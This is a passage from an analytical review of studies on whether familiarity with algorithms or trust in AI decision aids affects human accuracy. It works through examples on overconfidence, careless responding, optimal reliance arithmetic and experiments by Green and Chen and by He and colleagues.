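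| Self-rating | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Range | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with used-car prices | 0.012 | 1.01 | 0.94 to 1.09 | 0.77 |
| Familiarity with AI | 0.051 | 1.05 | 0.97 to 1.14 | 0.19 |
| Willingness to trust AI | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.98 to 1.14 | 0.16 |

None of the three had a measurable link with accuracy. Participants were right about 64% of the time, and at that level an odds ratio of 1.05 corresponds to a difference of about one percentage point. Even at the bottom of the odds ratio's range, a person one standard deviation more familiar with AI would have been less accurate by under one percentage point. The experiment therefore suggests that any harm from self-rated familiarity is small, at least when the aid is more accurate than the people using it.

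The researchers estimated all three links together, so the figure for familiarity with AI excludes any effect that works through willingness to trust AI. The misplaced-trust explanation depends on that effect. But people who were more willing to trust AI were, if anything, slightly more accurate, so including it would be unlikely to make familiarity a disadvantage. The trust questions were about AI in general, though, and people may have trusted this particular aid more or less.

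People who rated their familiarity with car prices one standard deviation higher had about 18% higher odds of rejecting the aid's advice when it was wrong (p = 0.025), or roughly 4 percentage points. Since they were hardly more accurate overall, they probably also rejected slightly more of the right advice, as the tutors did in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). The rating therefore seems to have measured something that affected behaviour, though it may have been confidence rather than skill.

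Participants also differed very little in underlying accuracy. If all of them had the same 64% chance of being right about each car, luck alone would give their scores over 16 cars a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 11.5. When scores differ mainly by luck, no personal characteristic can explain much of the difference, whether researchers measure it with a rating or a test. A longer task, or a sample that included car dealers, might reveal differences that this experiment could not.

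### Overconfidence

Some people rate themselves highly on almost everything, so they tend to say they know algorithms. They may also check their answers less or ignore good advice. High familiarity ratings would then correlate with poor decisions because of overconfidence, even if actual familiarity did no harm.

The claim that AI-literate people overestimate themselves the most comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, released in September 2024 and published in a journal in October 2025. In their first experiment, 246 Americans used ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and had to send it at least one message about each problem. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem.

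Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. People in an earlier study who had no AI solved 9.5, and ChatGPT alone solved 13.7. Participants were only slightly more confident in their right answers (82 on a 100-point scale) than in their wrong ones (77).

At the end, participants filled in a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, which covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. Someone who rated their technical understanding one standard deviation above average would overestimate by about 4.3 problems, compared with 3.5 for someone with an average rating. Critical appraisal and practical use had no clear link with overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues call the correlations rather small and advise interpreting them cautiously.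 However, they report the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 452 people could earn money by estimating their scores accurately.

The questionnaire measures how literate in AI people say they are, which makes the finding less paradoxical than popular accounts suggest. People who rated their understanding of AI highly also rated their performance on the problems highly. But self-rated technical understanding had a correlation of −0.06 with the number of right answers, well within the range of chance. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a familiarity rating partly measures a tendency to rate oneself highly. It provides no evidence that people who feel familiar with AI perform worse when they use it.

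In *Disparate Interactions*, by contrast, participants who rated themselves more confident in their predictions had lower scores (p = 0.019). Participants gave these ratings after the task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The pattern held both with and without the algorithm, so misplaced trust in the algorithm cannot be the main reason for it.

Green and Chen report no link between familiarity ratings and lower scores in that experiment, though one should have appeared there too if the ratings were mostly a sign of overconfidence. Familiarity and confidence ratings seem to overlap only partly. Some of the participants' other self-reports were accurate, since those who said that the algorithm had influenced them more had in fact followed it more closely. But their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no measurable relation to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants.

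Overconfidence may lead people to neglect an aid rather than follow it too readily. It seemed to have this effect in the experiments by Sieck and Arkes (2005), and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a similar result from a 2023 experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju.

People are not always overconfident after working with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, all five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group that had no AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 in the others. Anyone who explains a study's results by overconfidence therefore needs evidence that the people in that study were overconfident.

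### Careless answering

Careless responding, such as clicking through a study without reading, can produce the same pattern as trusting an aid too much. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) cites a common definition of it as responding with little motivation to follow the instructions, interpret the questions correctly or answer accurately. Careless responding is a particular concern in online surveys, which provide most of the evidence on familiarity.

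Suppose 1,000 people complete a study in which every decision has two possible answers. 900 of them pay attention and score 75%, and 90 of those 900 rate themselves very familiar with algorithms. The other 100 rush through and score 50%, which is what they would get by guessing. Because they tend to click the option at the end of the scale, 80 of them also rate themselves very familiar.

| | Attentive people (75% right) | Careless people (50% right) | Average score |
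|---|---|---|---|
| **Very familiar** | 90 | 80 | 63% |
| **Everyone else** | 810 | 20 | 74% |

The "very familiar" group scores 11 points lower, although familiarity does not affect anyone's score. Careless respondents are only a tenth of the sample but almost half of this group, because few attentive people claim to be very familiar.

Even if the 100 careless people click at random on a five-point scale, rather than favouring the top, 20 of them will land on "very familiar", twice the rate among attentive people. The averages are then 70% for the "very familiar" group and 73% for the rest. The same could happen in any study in which honest people give themselves low ratings, as they probably do for machine learning.

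Careless answering could also create an apparent link between familiarity and trust. If the 80 people who clicked "very familiar" also clicked the highest rating for trust, familiar people would appear to trust the aid more and decide less accurately. A mediation test might then support the misplaced-trust explanation, even though the careless participants had no real opinion of the aid. Wording some questions in the opposite direction helps prevent this, because someone who always clicks the same end of the scale contradicts themselves. The used-car study included one such question in its measure of trust.

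Careless answering can create a false link between familiarity and accuracy, but it can also hide a real one when people start carefully and then lose interest. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* notes that long questionnaires can tire or bore people until they stop paying attention. The LSAT experiment took 42 minutes on average, and participants rated their AI literacy only after solving all 20 problems. Anyone who had stopped reading by then would have had a genuine test score but meaningless ratings, and such responses tend to weaken the measured link.

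The main reply to this explanation is that researchers usually try to remove careless participants. They include questions that tell people which option to choose, test whether participants understood the instructions, or exclude those who finish too quickly. The table shows how many people researchers removed from four experiments.

| Experiment | Before exclusions | Analysed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
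| Green and Chen, 2018 | 601 | 554 | 8% |
| Green and Chen, 2020 | 2,685 | 2,140 | 20% |
| Fernandes and colleagues, first experiment | 274 | 246 | 10% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 255 | 240 | 6% |

The figures include people who did not finish, so not everyone removed was careless. In the used-car study, nobody failed both attention questions, and only one of the 240 people analysed failed either. Careless answering therefore probably had little effect on its results, and the study found no sign that people familiar with algorithms were less accurate. We would expect this if carelessness causes the link between familiarity and lower accuracy in other studies, but also if there was no link to begin with.

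Removing most of the careless people greatly reduces the false effect but doesn't eliminate it. In the invented example, suppose a check catches 80 of the 100 careless people, regardless of how they rated their familiarity. The "very familiar" group then averages 71% and everyone else 75%, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 4. A gap of that size could still look like a real but modest effect in a large study.

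Some checks also miss certain kinds of careless participants. Suresh and colleagues repeated eight questions and kept people who answered most of them the same way both times. This would catch many people who clicked at random, but someone who always chose the first option could pass. The researchers acknowledge that they could not make sure participants paid attention throughout.

Carelessness seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in unaided scores from 0.756 in Green and Chen's 2018 experiment to 0.72 in their 2020 one. If attentive people were equally accurate in both, about a third of the 2020 participants would have had to click at random to produce that drop. That many random clickers are unlikely to have passed the attention and comprehension checks, so the different defendants or a different mix of workers probably mattered too.

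Other researchers can seldom tell how much the exclusions changed the results. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026), which develops methods for detecting inattentive respondents, reports that most published studies release their data only after removing them. If researchers released the excluded answers too, others could check whether the people who failed the checks had rated themselves unusually familiar with algorithms, and whether the link between familiarity and accuracy depended on including them.

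## Can too much trust lower accuracy? The arithmetic

Overconfidence and careless answering could link familiarity to poor decisions even if nobody trusted the aid too much. Whether too much trust could also create this link depends partly on how accurate the aid is, how accurate people already are when they use it, and whether extra trust leads them to accept right advice, wrong advice or both.

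### Accuracy in a two-option task

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving or rejecting each loan application, and an officer makes the final decision. Three numbers determine how often the officer is right:

- *a*, the share of the software's recommendations that are right
- *f*, the share of right recommendations that the officer follows
- *g*, the share of wrong recommendations that the officer follows

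The officer is right after following right advice, which happens in *a* × *f* of all cases. The officer is also right after rejecting wrong advice, because there are only two options. Wrong advice makes up 1 − *a* of all cases, and the officer rejects a share 1 − *g* of it. So:

accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·(1 − g)

If the software is right 80% of the time, and the officer follows 80% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, the officer's accuracy is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 74%.

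Now suppose the officer comes to trust the software more without getting better at spotting its mistakes, so that *f* and *g* both rise by the same amount, *d*. The officer gains *a* × *d* from following more right advice and loses (1 − *a*) × *d* from following more wrong advice:

change in accuracy = (2a − 1)·d

This is a gain whenever the aid is right more than half the time. In the example, if *f* and *g* each rise by 10 points, the officer's accuracy rises by 6 points, to 80%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same slope for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all.

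Extra trust can still lower accuracy if it mostly makes people accept wrong advice. Accuracy falls only if the rise in *g* is more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times the rise in *f*. The table shows this ratio for aids of different accuracy.

| Aid's accuracy | Accuracy falls if *g* rises more than this many times as much as *f* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the aid was right in 75% of cases, the richer display raised *f* by 9.6 points and *g* by 8.4. Those changes would raise accuracy by about 5 points. With the same rise in *f*, accuracy would fall only if *g* rose by more than 28.8 points.

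Some changes do increase reliance on wrong advice more than on correct advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with an aid that was right about 8 of them. People who also saw the predicted financial result of each option tended to follow the aid more, especially when it was wrong. The misplaced-trust explanation needs this kind of effect, but here it came from the display rather than from familiarity. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

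### Who loses by trusting more

People who already follow nearly all right advice have little room to follow more of it, so *f* and *g* cannot keep rising equally. A more general calculation allows for this. Suppose someone's accuracy with the aid is *c*, and they start accepting a random share *t* of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Accepting all of them would mean always following the aid, which gives an accuracy of *a*. Accepting a random half would take them half of the way there. In general:

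new accuracy = c + t·(a − c)

Always following the aid therefore lowers accuracy only for people who are already more accurate than the aid. If the software is right 80% of the time, an officer who is right 74% of the time would improve to 80% by always following it, while one who reaches 86% by catching many of the software's mistakes would drop to 80%.

The loss is usually small. If the second officer starts accepting a tenth of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, their accuracy falls by 0.6 points. To lose 5 points, they would have to accept more than four-fifths of those recommendations. Undiscriminating trust can therefore lower accuracy, but the loss is large only if people's reliance changes greatly or the aid is much worse than they are.

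Most people who use an aid are probably not in the second officer's position. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which people with an AI system did worse than the system alone. The same was true in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). On average, such people would do better by following the aid more often, even if they chose the extra cases at random.

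### The break-even point

In the 2020 experiment by Suresh and colleagues, *f* was 0.905 and *g* was 0.713. Without advice, participants were right 65.3% of the time, averaged over the two tasks. The table shows how accurate they would be with aids of different quality if they kept following right and wrong advice at these rates.

| Aid's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the aid | Change from 65.3% in points |
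|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 59.6% | −5.7 |
| 59% | 65.3% | 0 |
| 70% | 72.0% | +6.7 |
| 80% | 78.1% | +12.8 |
| 90% | 84.3% | +19.0 |

The behaviour that lowered accuracy in the experiment would raise it with any aid that is right more than about 59% of the time. If the systems had performed at their normal accuracy of 72% to 93%, participants would have been right about 73% to 86% of the time.

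The break-even point is higher for people who are better at the task. It is about 53% for the animal pictures, where unaided accuracy was 58.7%, and 66% for the crowds, where unaided accuracy was 71.9%. So if two people are equally inclined to trust an aid, the one who knows the task better needs a better aid to break even.

These figures also imply that accepting every recommendation would lower participants' accuracy if the aid were right less than about 75% of the time. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, participants would score 72.0%, which is 2 points higher than if they accepted every recommendation. They would score 78.1% if the aid were right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would then raise their accuracy by about 2 points.

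These estimates assume that *f* and *g* stay fixed when the aid's accuracy changes, but people who notice many mistakes may reject more advice. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. If people adjust this way, a poor aid does less harm than the table implies.

The break-even point also depends on the kind of mistake. Half of the wrong recommendations in the experiment came with warning signs, such as a blurred photograph. If none had, participants would have followed about 77% of them, and the break-even point would have risen to about 63%.

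An experiment in which half the advice is wrong is a good way to measure how often people accept mistakes, but it exaggerates how much trust lowers accuracy. At *a* = 0.5, following all advice more often does not improve accuracy, and people who do better than chance on their own become less accurate if they defer to the aid at random. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also made their advice randomly right or wrong, so a link between trust and poor accuracy in their task might not appear with a useful aid.

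### Trusting too often or trusting the wrong advice

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary among people who follow an aid equally often. Someone who follows 70% of the recommendations of an aid that is right 70% of the time could decide correctly in 40% to 100% of cases. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is 58%.

Guo and colleagues distinguish "reliance loss," which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, from "discrimination loss," which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and follows the aid equally often, but in the cases where its advantage is greatest.

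The experienced lender described earlier disagrees with his bank's software about 20 of 100 applications. The software is right about 15 of these, and he is right about 5. They are both right about 70 of the other 80. We assume that the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement. The table shows how accurate he would be under three approaches.

| How he handles the disagreements | Accepts the software when it is right | Accepts the software when it is wrong | Right decisions out of 100 |
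|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 90 |
| Accepts too often but chooses well | 15 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 87 |
| Accepts the ideal number but chooses badly | 11 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 82 |

Trusting the software too often costs him 3 right decisions, while choosing the wrong cases costs him 8.

Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this over-reliance lowered their performance very little, even though the original researchers suspected it was why explanations had not helped. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

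This may be because Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. When *a* and *c* are close, deferring more or less often changes accuracy very little. The result might differ with an aid much more or less accurate than its users.

In another of the reanalysed experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. The two groups lost similar amounts of accuracy by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, but those who knew its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. Making people more or less trusting would therefore not have produced the same improvement.

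Guo and colleagues also point out that the usual definition of over-reliance can lead to contradictory conclusions. If the aid were right 80% of the time, the participants in Suresh and colleagues' study would score 78.1%, so they would do better by following it every time. Yet they would already be accepting 71% of its wrong recommendations, which many researchers would call serious over-reliance.

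### The best weight on numerical advice

When the answer is a number, people can trust an aid too much even if they move only part of the way to its estimate. The best weight of advice depends on how large the person's and the aid's errors usually are, and on whether they tend to make the same errors.

Let *p* be the typical size of the person's error and *q* that of the aid's, both measured as the square root of the average squared error. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. Someone who gives the advice a weight of *w* ends up with an error made of 1 − *w* parts their own and *w* parts the aid's. The average squared error is then:

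(1 − w)²p² + w²q² + 2w(1 − w)rpq

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight = (p² − rpq) ÷ (p² + q² − 2rpq)

In 1969, Bates and Granger introduced this method for combining two forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) lists the method's main assumptions: neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the weights add up to one, and the penalty for an error grows with its square.

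Over-trust can now have an exact meaning, which is giving the advice more than the best weight. The table shows how that weight varies.

| Person's error | Aid's error | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

In the experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019) and Mahmud and colleagues (2024), people gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45. This would be far too little for the good aid in the first row and too much for the poor one in the last. In the 2022 experiment by Tse and colleagues, the poor algorithm was off by 18.4%, while practised students were off by about 8%. Those students should have given it a weight of roughly 0.16 at most, unless its errors tended to offset theirs.

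People who give an aid more than the best weight can still do better than they would alone. The average squared error rises equally on both sides of the best weight, so the final estimate is worse on average than the person's own only when the weight is more than twice the best one. If the aid is at least as accurate as the person, the best weight is 0.5 or more, so even adopting the aid's estimates completely does not increase the average squared error. With the poor aid in the last row and unrelated errors, any weight above 0.4 makes the final estimate worse on average than the person's own.

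In Mahmud and colleagues' study, greater familiarity with algorithms was estimated to add about 0.03 to the weight. An increase that small would make little difference here. If errors are unrelated, moving from 0.45 to 0.48 would reduce the typical final error from 11.9 to 11.5 with the good aid and raise it from 10.5 to 10.9 with the poor aid. Both changes are less than 4%, so a large loss of accuracy among familiar users would need another explanation.

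### Shared errors and private information

People are unlikely to know the best weight. Even statisticians have to estimate it from past errors, and *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) warns that estimates from small samples are unreliable. Someone who has seen an aid's advice on ten cases has very little data for estimating the weight.

People may also overlook how often the aid makes the same mistakes they do. A 2023 working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this neglect of correlation in its model of when AI assistance improves or impairs human decisions.

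If the true correlation between a person's errors and the aid's is 0.3, someone who assumes it is zero will give the good aid in the table a weight of 0.80 instead of 0.89, and the poor aid 0.20 instead of 0.11. They will trust the good aid too little and the poor one too much, even if they know exactly how accurate each one is.

A weight that is right on average can also be wrong in individual cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they have important information that it lacks. Suppose a car dealer's usual error is twice the algorithm's, and their errors are unrelated. He should then give the algorithm's estimates a weight of 0.8. But if he finds rust that the car's written description doesn't mention, and his error falls to half the algorithm's, the best weight is 0.2. Keeping it at 0.8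 would be over-trust on that car, even though his general opinion of the algorithm is correct.

### Trust in a face-matching aid

In a face-matching experiment published in 2024, the aid was much better than its users. Researchers asked 160 people in the United States to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 more with a simulated facial-recognition system, which was right on 38 of them. They knew the system was right 95% of the time, and they rated their trust in it before using it.

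Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. The 130 people who said they trusted the system had a median improvement of 10 points, compared with 6.25 points for the 30 who did not. The researchers also subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. People with a higher result achieved more of the possible improvement (a correlation of 0.32). Trust was also positively correlated with accuracy in the aided part of the task (0.25), whereas the misplaced-trust explanation implies a negative correlation.

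People who trusted the system accepted more of its mistakes. Without its advice, both groups were right on about 78% of the pairs that it got wrong. With its advice, the figure fell to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not. But these pairs were only 5% of the task, so the gap of about 14 points lowered the trusting group's overall accuracy by about 0.7 points. Following slightly more of the right advice was enough to make up for this.

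Participants would still have done better, on average, by accepting every recommendation. Many seem to have expected to overrule the system, since they predicted an average accuracy of 81.5% with its help. A minority used the system very well, including 15 people who corrected both of its mistakes and made none of their own.

The experiment did not assign people to trust or distrust the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Each person also saw only two wrong recommendations. The researchers measured trust but not familiarity with algorithms, so the results bear only on the part of the misplaced-trust explanation that links trust to accuracy.

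### Other reasons why trusting people may be less accurate

A study may find that people who trust an aid more are less accurate, even when trust did not cause their mistakes. One possible reason is that they are less skilled at the task and have good reason to seek help. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. A novice who is right 55% of the time alone, and who defers to the aid in a random 80% of disagreements, will be right 75% of the time. A more skilled person who is right 75% of the time alone, and who defers in a random 30% of disagreements, will be right 76.5% of the time. The novice trusts the aid more and is less accurate, but gains 20 percentage points from using it, while the skilled person gains only 1.5. If the novice trusted the aid less, the gap in accuracy between them would grow.

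Trusting people may also be worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and two people each follow 70% of its recommendations. One follows 80% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice, and is right 78% of the time. The other follows 70% of both and is right 62% of the time. The second person may well report more trust, because someone who does not notice an aid's mistakes has little reason to distrust it. In that case, failing to notice mistakes would explain both the trust and the low accuracy.

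Trust and discrimination can be hard to separate, because trust may stop people from checking. To find out which comes first, researchers would need either to measure how well people recognise mistakes before they form an opinion of the aid, or to vary their trust in an experiment.

People may also say they trust an aid but not act on its advice, often because they trust themselves more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people underreacted to AI predictions more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they had too little confidence in the AI. Someone who rates the aid 9 out of 10 and themselves 10 out of 10 may ignore good advice and lose accuracy. A researcher who compared only trust ratings and accuracy might conclude that this person trusted the aid too much, when they had relied on it too little.

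The table shows how researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing trusting people with others who use the same aid.

| Explanation | Trusting people's first answers | Right advice they follow | Wrong advice they follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | About as accurate as others' | The same amount or somewhat more | Much more |
| Poorer unaided skill | Less accurate | More, often with a larger gain from the aid | More |
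| Poorer discrimination | About as accurate as others' | Less | More |
| Stated trust not acted on | About as accurate as others' | No more, and perhaps less | No more, and perhaps less |

"Much more" means *g* rises by more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times the rise in *f*, so researchers also need to know the aid's accuracy. They need each person's first answer, the advice, the final answer, the correct answer, and a trust rating from before the task. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates separately how often people switched when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

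Many studies do not report results in this form. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only 5 reported accuracy for cases in which the person and the AI had at first disagreed. Readers can tell from overall accuracy if trusting people did worse, but not whether they started with less skill, accepted more wrong advice or ignored advice that would have helped.

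## What happens when familiarity or trust is changed by experiment

A study that only observes people, however detailed, cannot show that familiarity causes good or bad decisions, because people do not become familiar with algorithms at random. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues of clinicians choosing treatments. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar". This is weaker evidence against the misplaced-trust explanation than it appears, because the two groups may also have differed in age, training or confidence. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive a lesson, a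 warning or a different kind of aid.

### What a mediation analysis assumes

Researchers who have only survey answers often use mediation analysis to test an explanation such as misplaced trust. They estimate how much more people trust the aid if they are familiar with algorithms, and how much less accurate people with more trust are than equally familiar people with less. They then multiply the two estimates and treat the product as the harm that familiarity does through trust.

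This works only if nothing else affects both trust and accuracy. Skill at the task, for example, can affect both.

Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers and chooses 100 at random to take a course on algorithms. Half of the officers in each group are skilled and make the right decision 80% of the time, while the others are right 60% of the time. Trust in the bank's software doesn't affect anyone's accuracy. But unskilled officers are more likely to trust the software, and the course raises the share of officers with high trust by 20 percentage points.

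| | High trust | Low trust | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No course** | 10 skilled, 30 unskilled: 65.0% right | 40 skilled, 20 unskilled: 73.3% right | 70% right |
| **Course** | 20 skilled, 40 unskilled: 66.7% right | 30 skilled, 10 unskilled: 75.0% right | 70% right |

In both rows, officers with high trust are 8.3 points less accurate than officers with low trust. A mediation analysis multiplies this gap by the 20-point rise in trust and produces estimates of two effects that don't exist: a 1.7-point loss of accuracy because the course made officers too trusting and, since overall accuracy did not change, a separate 1.7-point gain from the course.

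The bank assigned the course at random, but not trust. Surveys don't assign familiarity at random either, so they have more possible sources of error. The bank could reduce the error by comparing officers who were equally accurate before they saw the software's advice, but this would not account for influences the bank had not measured, such as carelessness.

A better test would change trust directly. The bank could again assign officers at random, with some practising on cases the software gets right and others on cases it gets wrong. But the officers would also learn something about where the software fails, so their knowledge would change along with their trust.

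### Correcting people's view of their own ability

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tried to change how people judged their own skill. They recruited 314 people through Prolific and kept the 249 who passed every attention check. Each person answered 16 multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's advice. The questions came in batches of six, four and six. The researchers set the AI to give correct advice on four questions in each batch of six and on two in the batch of four. After each batch of six, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

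Some participants, chosen at random, received a tutorial with the middle four questions. The tutorial showed the correct answer and, if the participant had chosen a different one, explained why that choice was wrong. The others answered the same questions without feedback. The table shows how people did on the first six questions, before anyone had seen the tutorial.

| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | Final accuracy |
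|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Correct | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely on the aid too little. This would support the third view, that people who feel capable reject good advice. But the researchers grouped people partly by their scores. Someone who expected four right answers and got two, perhaps through bad luck, counted as overestimating. Rejecting advice that was usually right also lowered people's scores, so it could have put them in the overestimating group even if they rejected the advice for a reason other than overconfidence.

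The tutorial seemed to have opposite effects on the two groups that had misjudged their scores. The next table shows how the 87 people in these groups who received the tutorial did on the six questions before it and the six after.

| | Underestimated at first (37 people): before | After | Overestimated at first (50 people): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
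| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

After the tutorial, these people estimated their own scores more accurately, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves also seemed to use the advice better, although none of their gains in the paper's table met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. Those who had underestimated themselves clearly did worse. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made this group too confident, or put them off the AI by revealing its mistakes.

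Luck could produce much of the same pattern. If everyone had a 57% chance (the average score) of answering each question correctly, scores over 12 questions would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 16. People who score unusually high or low on six questions therefore tend to score closer to the average on the next six, with or without a tutorial.

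A fairer test compares everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not. In that comparison, He and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy on the final questions. They suggest that gains in one group cancelled out losses in the other. That is possible, but the result would look similar if the tutorial had little effect on anyone.

He and colleagues also report that better self-assessment "accounted for" 59.3% of the overestimating group's improvement in accuracy. They measured self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a rise in the actual score automatically lowers this measure. If estimated and actual scores changed independently and by similar amounts, the same calculation would give 50%. The figure is therefore weak evidence that better self-assessment caused better decisions.

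The tutorial did not change trust, which averaged 3.00 before it and 3.02 after it on a five-point scale, so the experiment did not test the links from familiarity to trust or from trust to accuracy. He et al. mention an experiment by Schaffer et al. in which people who felt very familiar with the task reported more trust in an assistant but relied on it less. The misplaced-trust explanation requires greater trust to lead to greater reliance, which did not happen in that experiment.

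### Changing people's experience with the aid

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), changed what people experienced as they used an aid. In March 2019, 1,156 workers on Mechanical Turk estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. The scoring rule was the one from *Disparate Interactions*, in which 1 is a perfect score. Chance placed each participant in one of six conditions:

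- no algorithm
- the algorithm's prediction shown with the case
- the algorithm's prediction already filled in as the answer, which people could change
- a prediction of one's own first, then the algorithm's prediction and a chance to revise
- the algorithm's prediction with a list of the facts that had most raised or lowered it
- the algorithm's prediction, followed by the true outcome after each case

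The table gives the average scores for four of these conditions and for the algorithm alone. Scores in the other two conditions were better than with no algorithm, but not measurably different from scores when people were only shown the prediction.

| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Prediction shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
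| Own prediction first | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Learning the true outcomes lowered participants' scores. For predictions about defendants, it cancelled nearly all the benefit of having an algorithm. The share of participants who gave exactly the algorithm's prediction was 42.9% on the first case, before any feedback, and averaged 26.4% over the other 39 cases. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for borrowers, and participants also moved towards 100%.

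Participants seem to have taken each outcome as showing what they should have predicted. If a defendant with a 30% risk keeps to the terms of release, 0% looks like the better answer in hindsight. But over many such defendants, always answering 30% gives an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for always answering 0% and 0.30 for always answering 100%.

This partly supports the third view, because people followed a good aid less as they gained experience and scored worse as a result. But the cause seems to have been a misunderstanding of probability rather than pride in their own judgment. Feedback was more useful in the 2022 share-price experiment by Tse and colleagues, but those students learned how large their errors were, whereas it is hard to judge a 30% prediction by a single yes-or-no outcome.

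Participants did best when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. Even these initial predictions were better than those of people who had no algorithm, scoring 0.772 against 0.750 for defendants and 0.799 against 0.757 for borrowers. Roughly 70% of the advantage over having no algorithm was already present in the initial predictions. Green and Chen think seeing the algorithm's predictions on earlier cases had taught participants how to judge later ones. Initial predictions about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about borrowers improved sharply after the first case.

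This somewhat supports the second view, since experience with a good aid apparently taught people about the task. Expecting to see the algorithm's answer may also have made them think harder, but Portela and colleagues (2024) found lower accuracy among people who expected such help.

In both tasks, average scores tended to be higher in the conditions where people matched the algorithm's prediction more often (p = 0.012 for defendants and 0.055 for borrowers). The accuracy formula implies a similar pattern for any aid that is more accurate than its users. But the conditions differed in other ways too, so greater reliance may not have caused all of the improvement.

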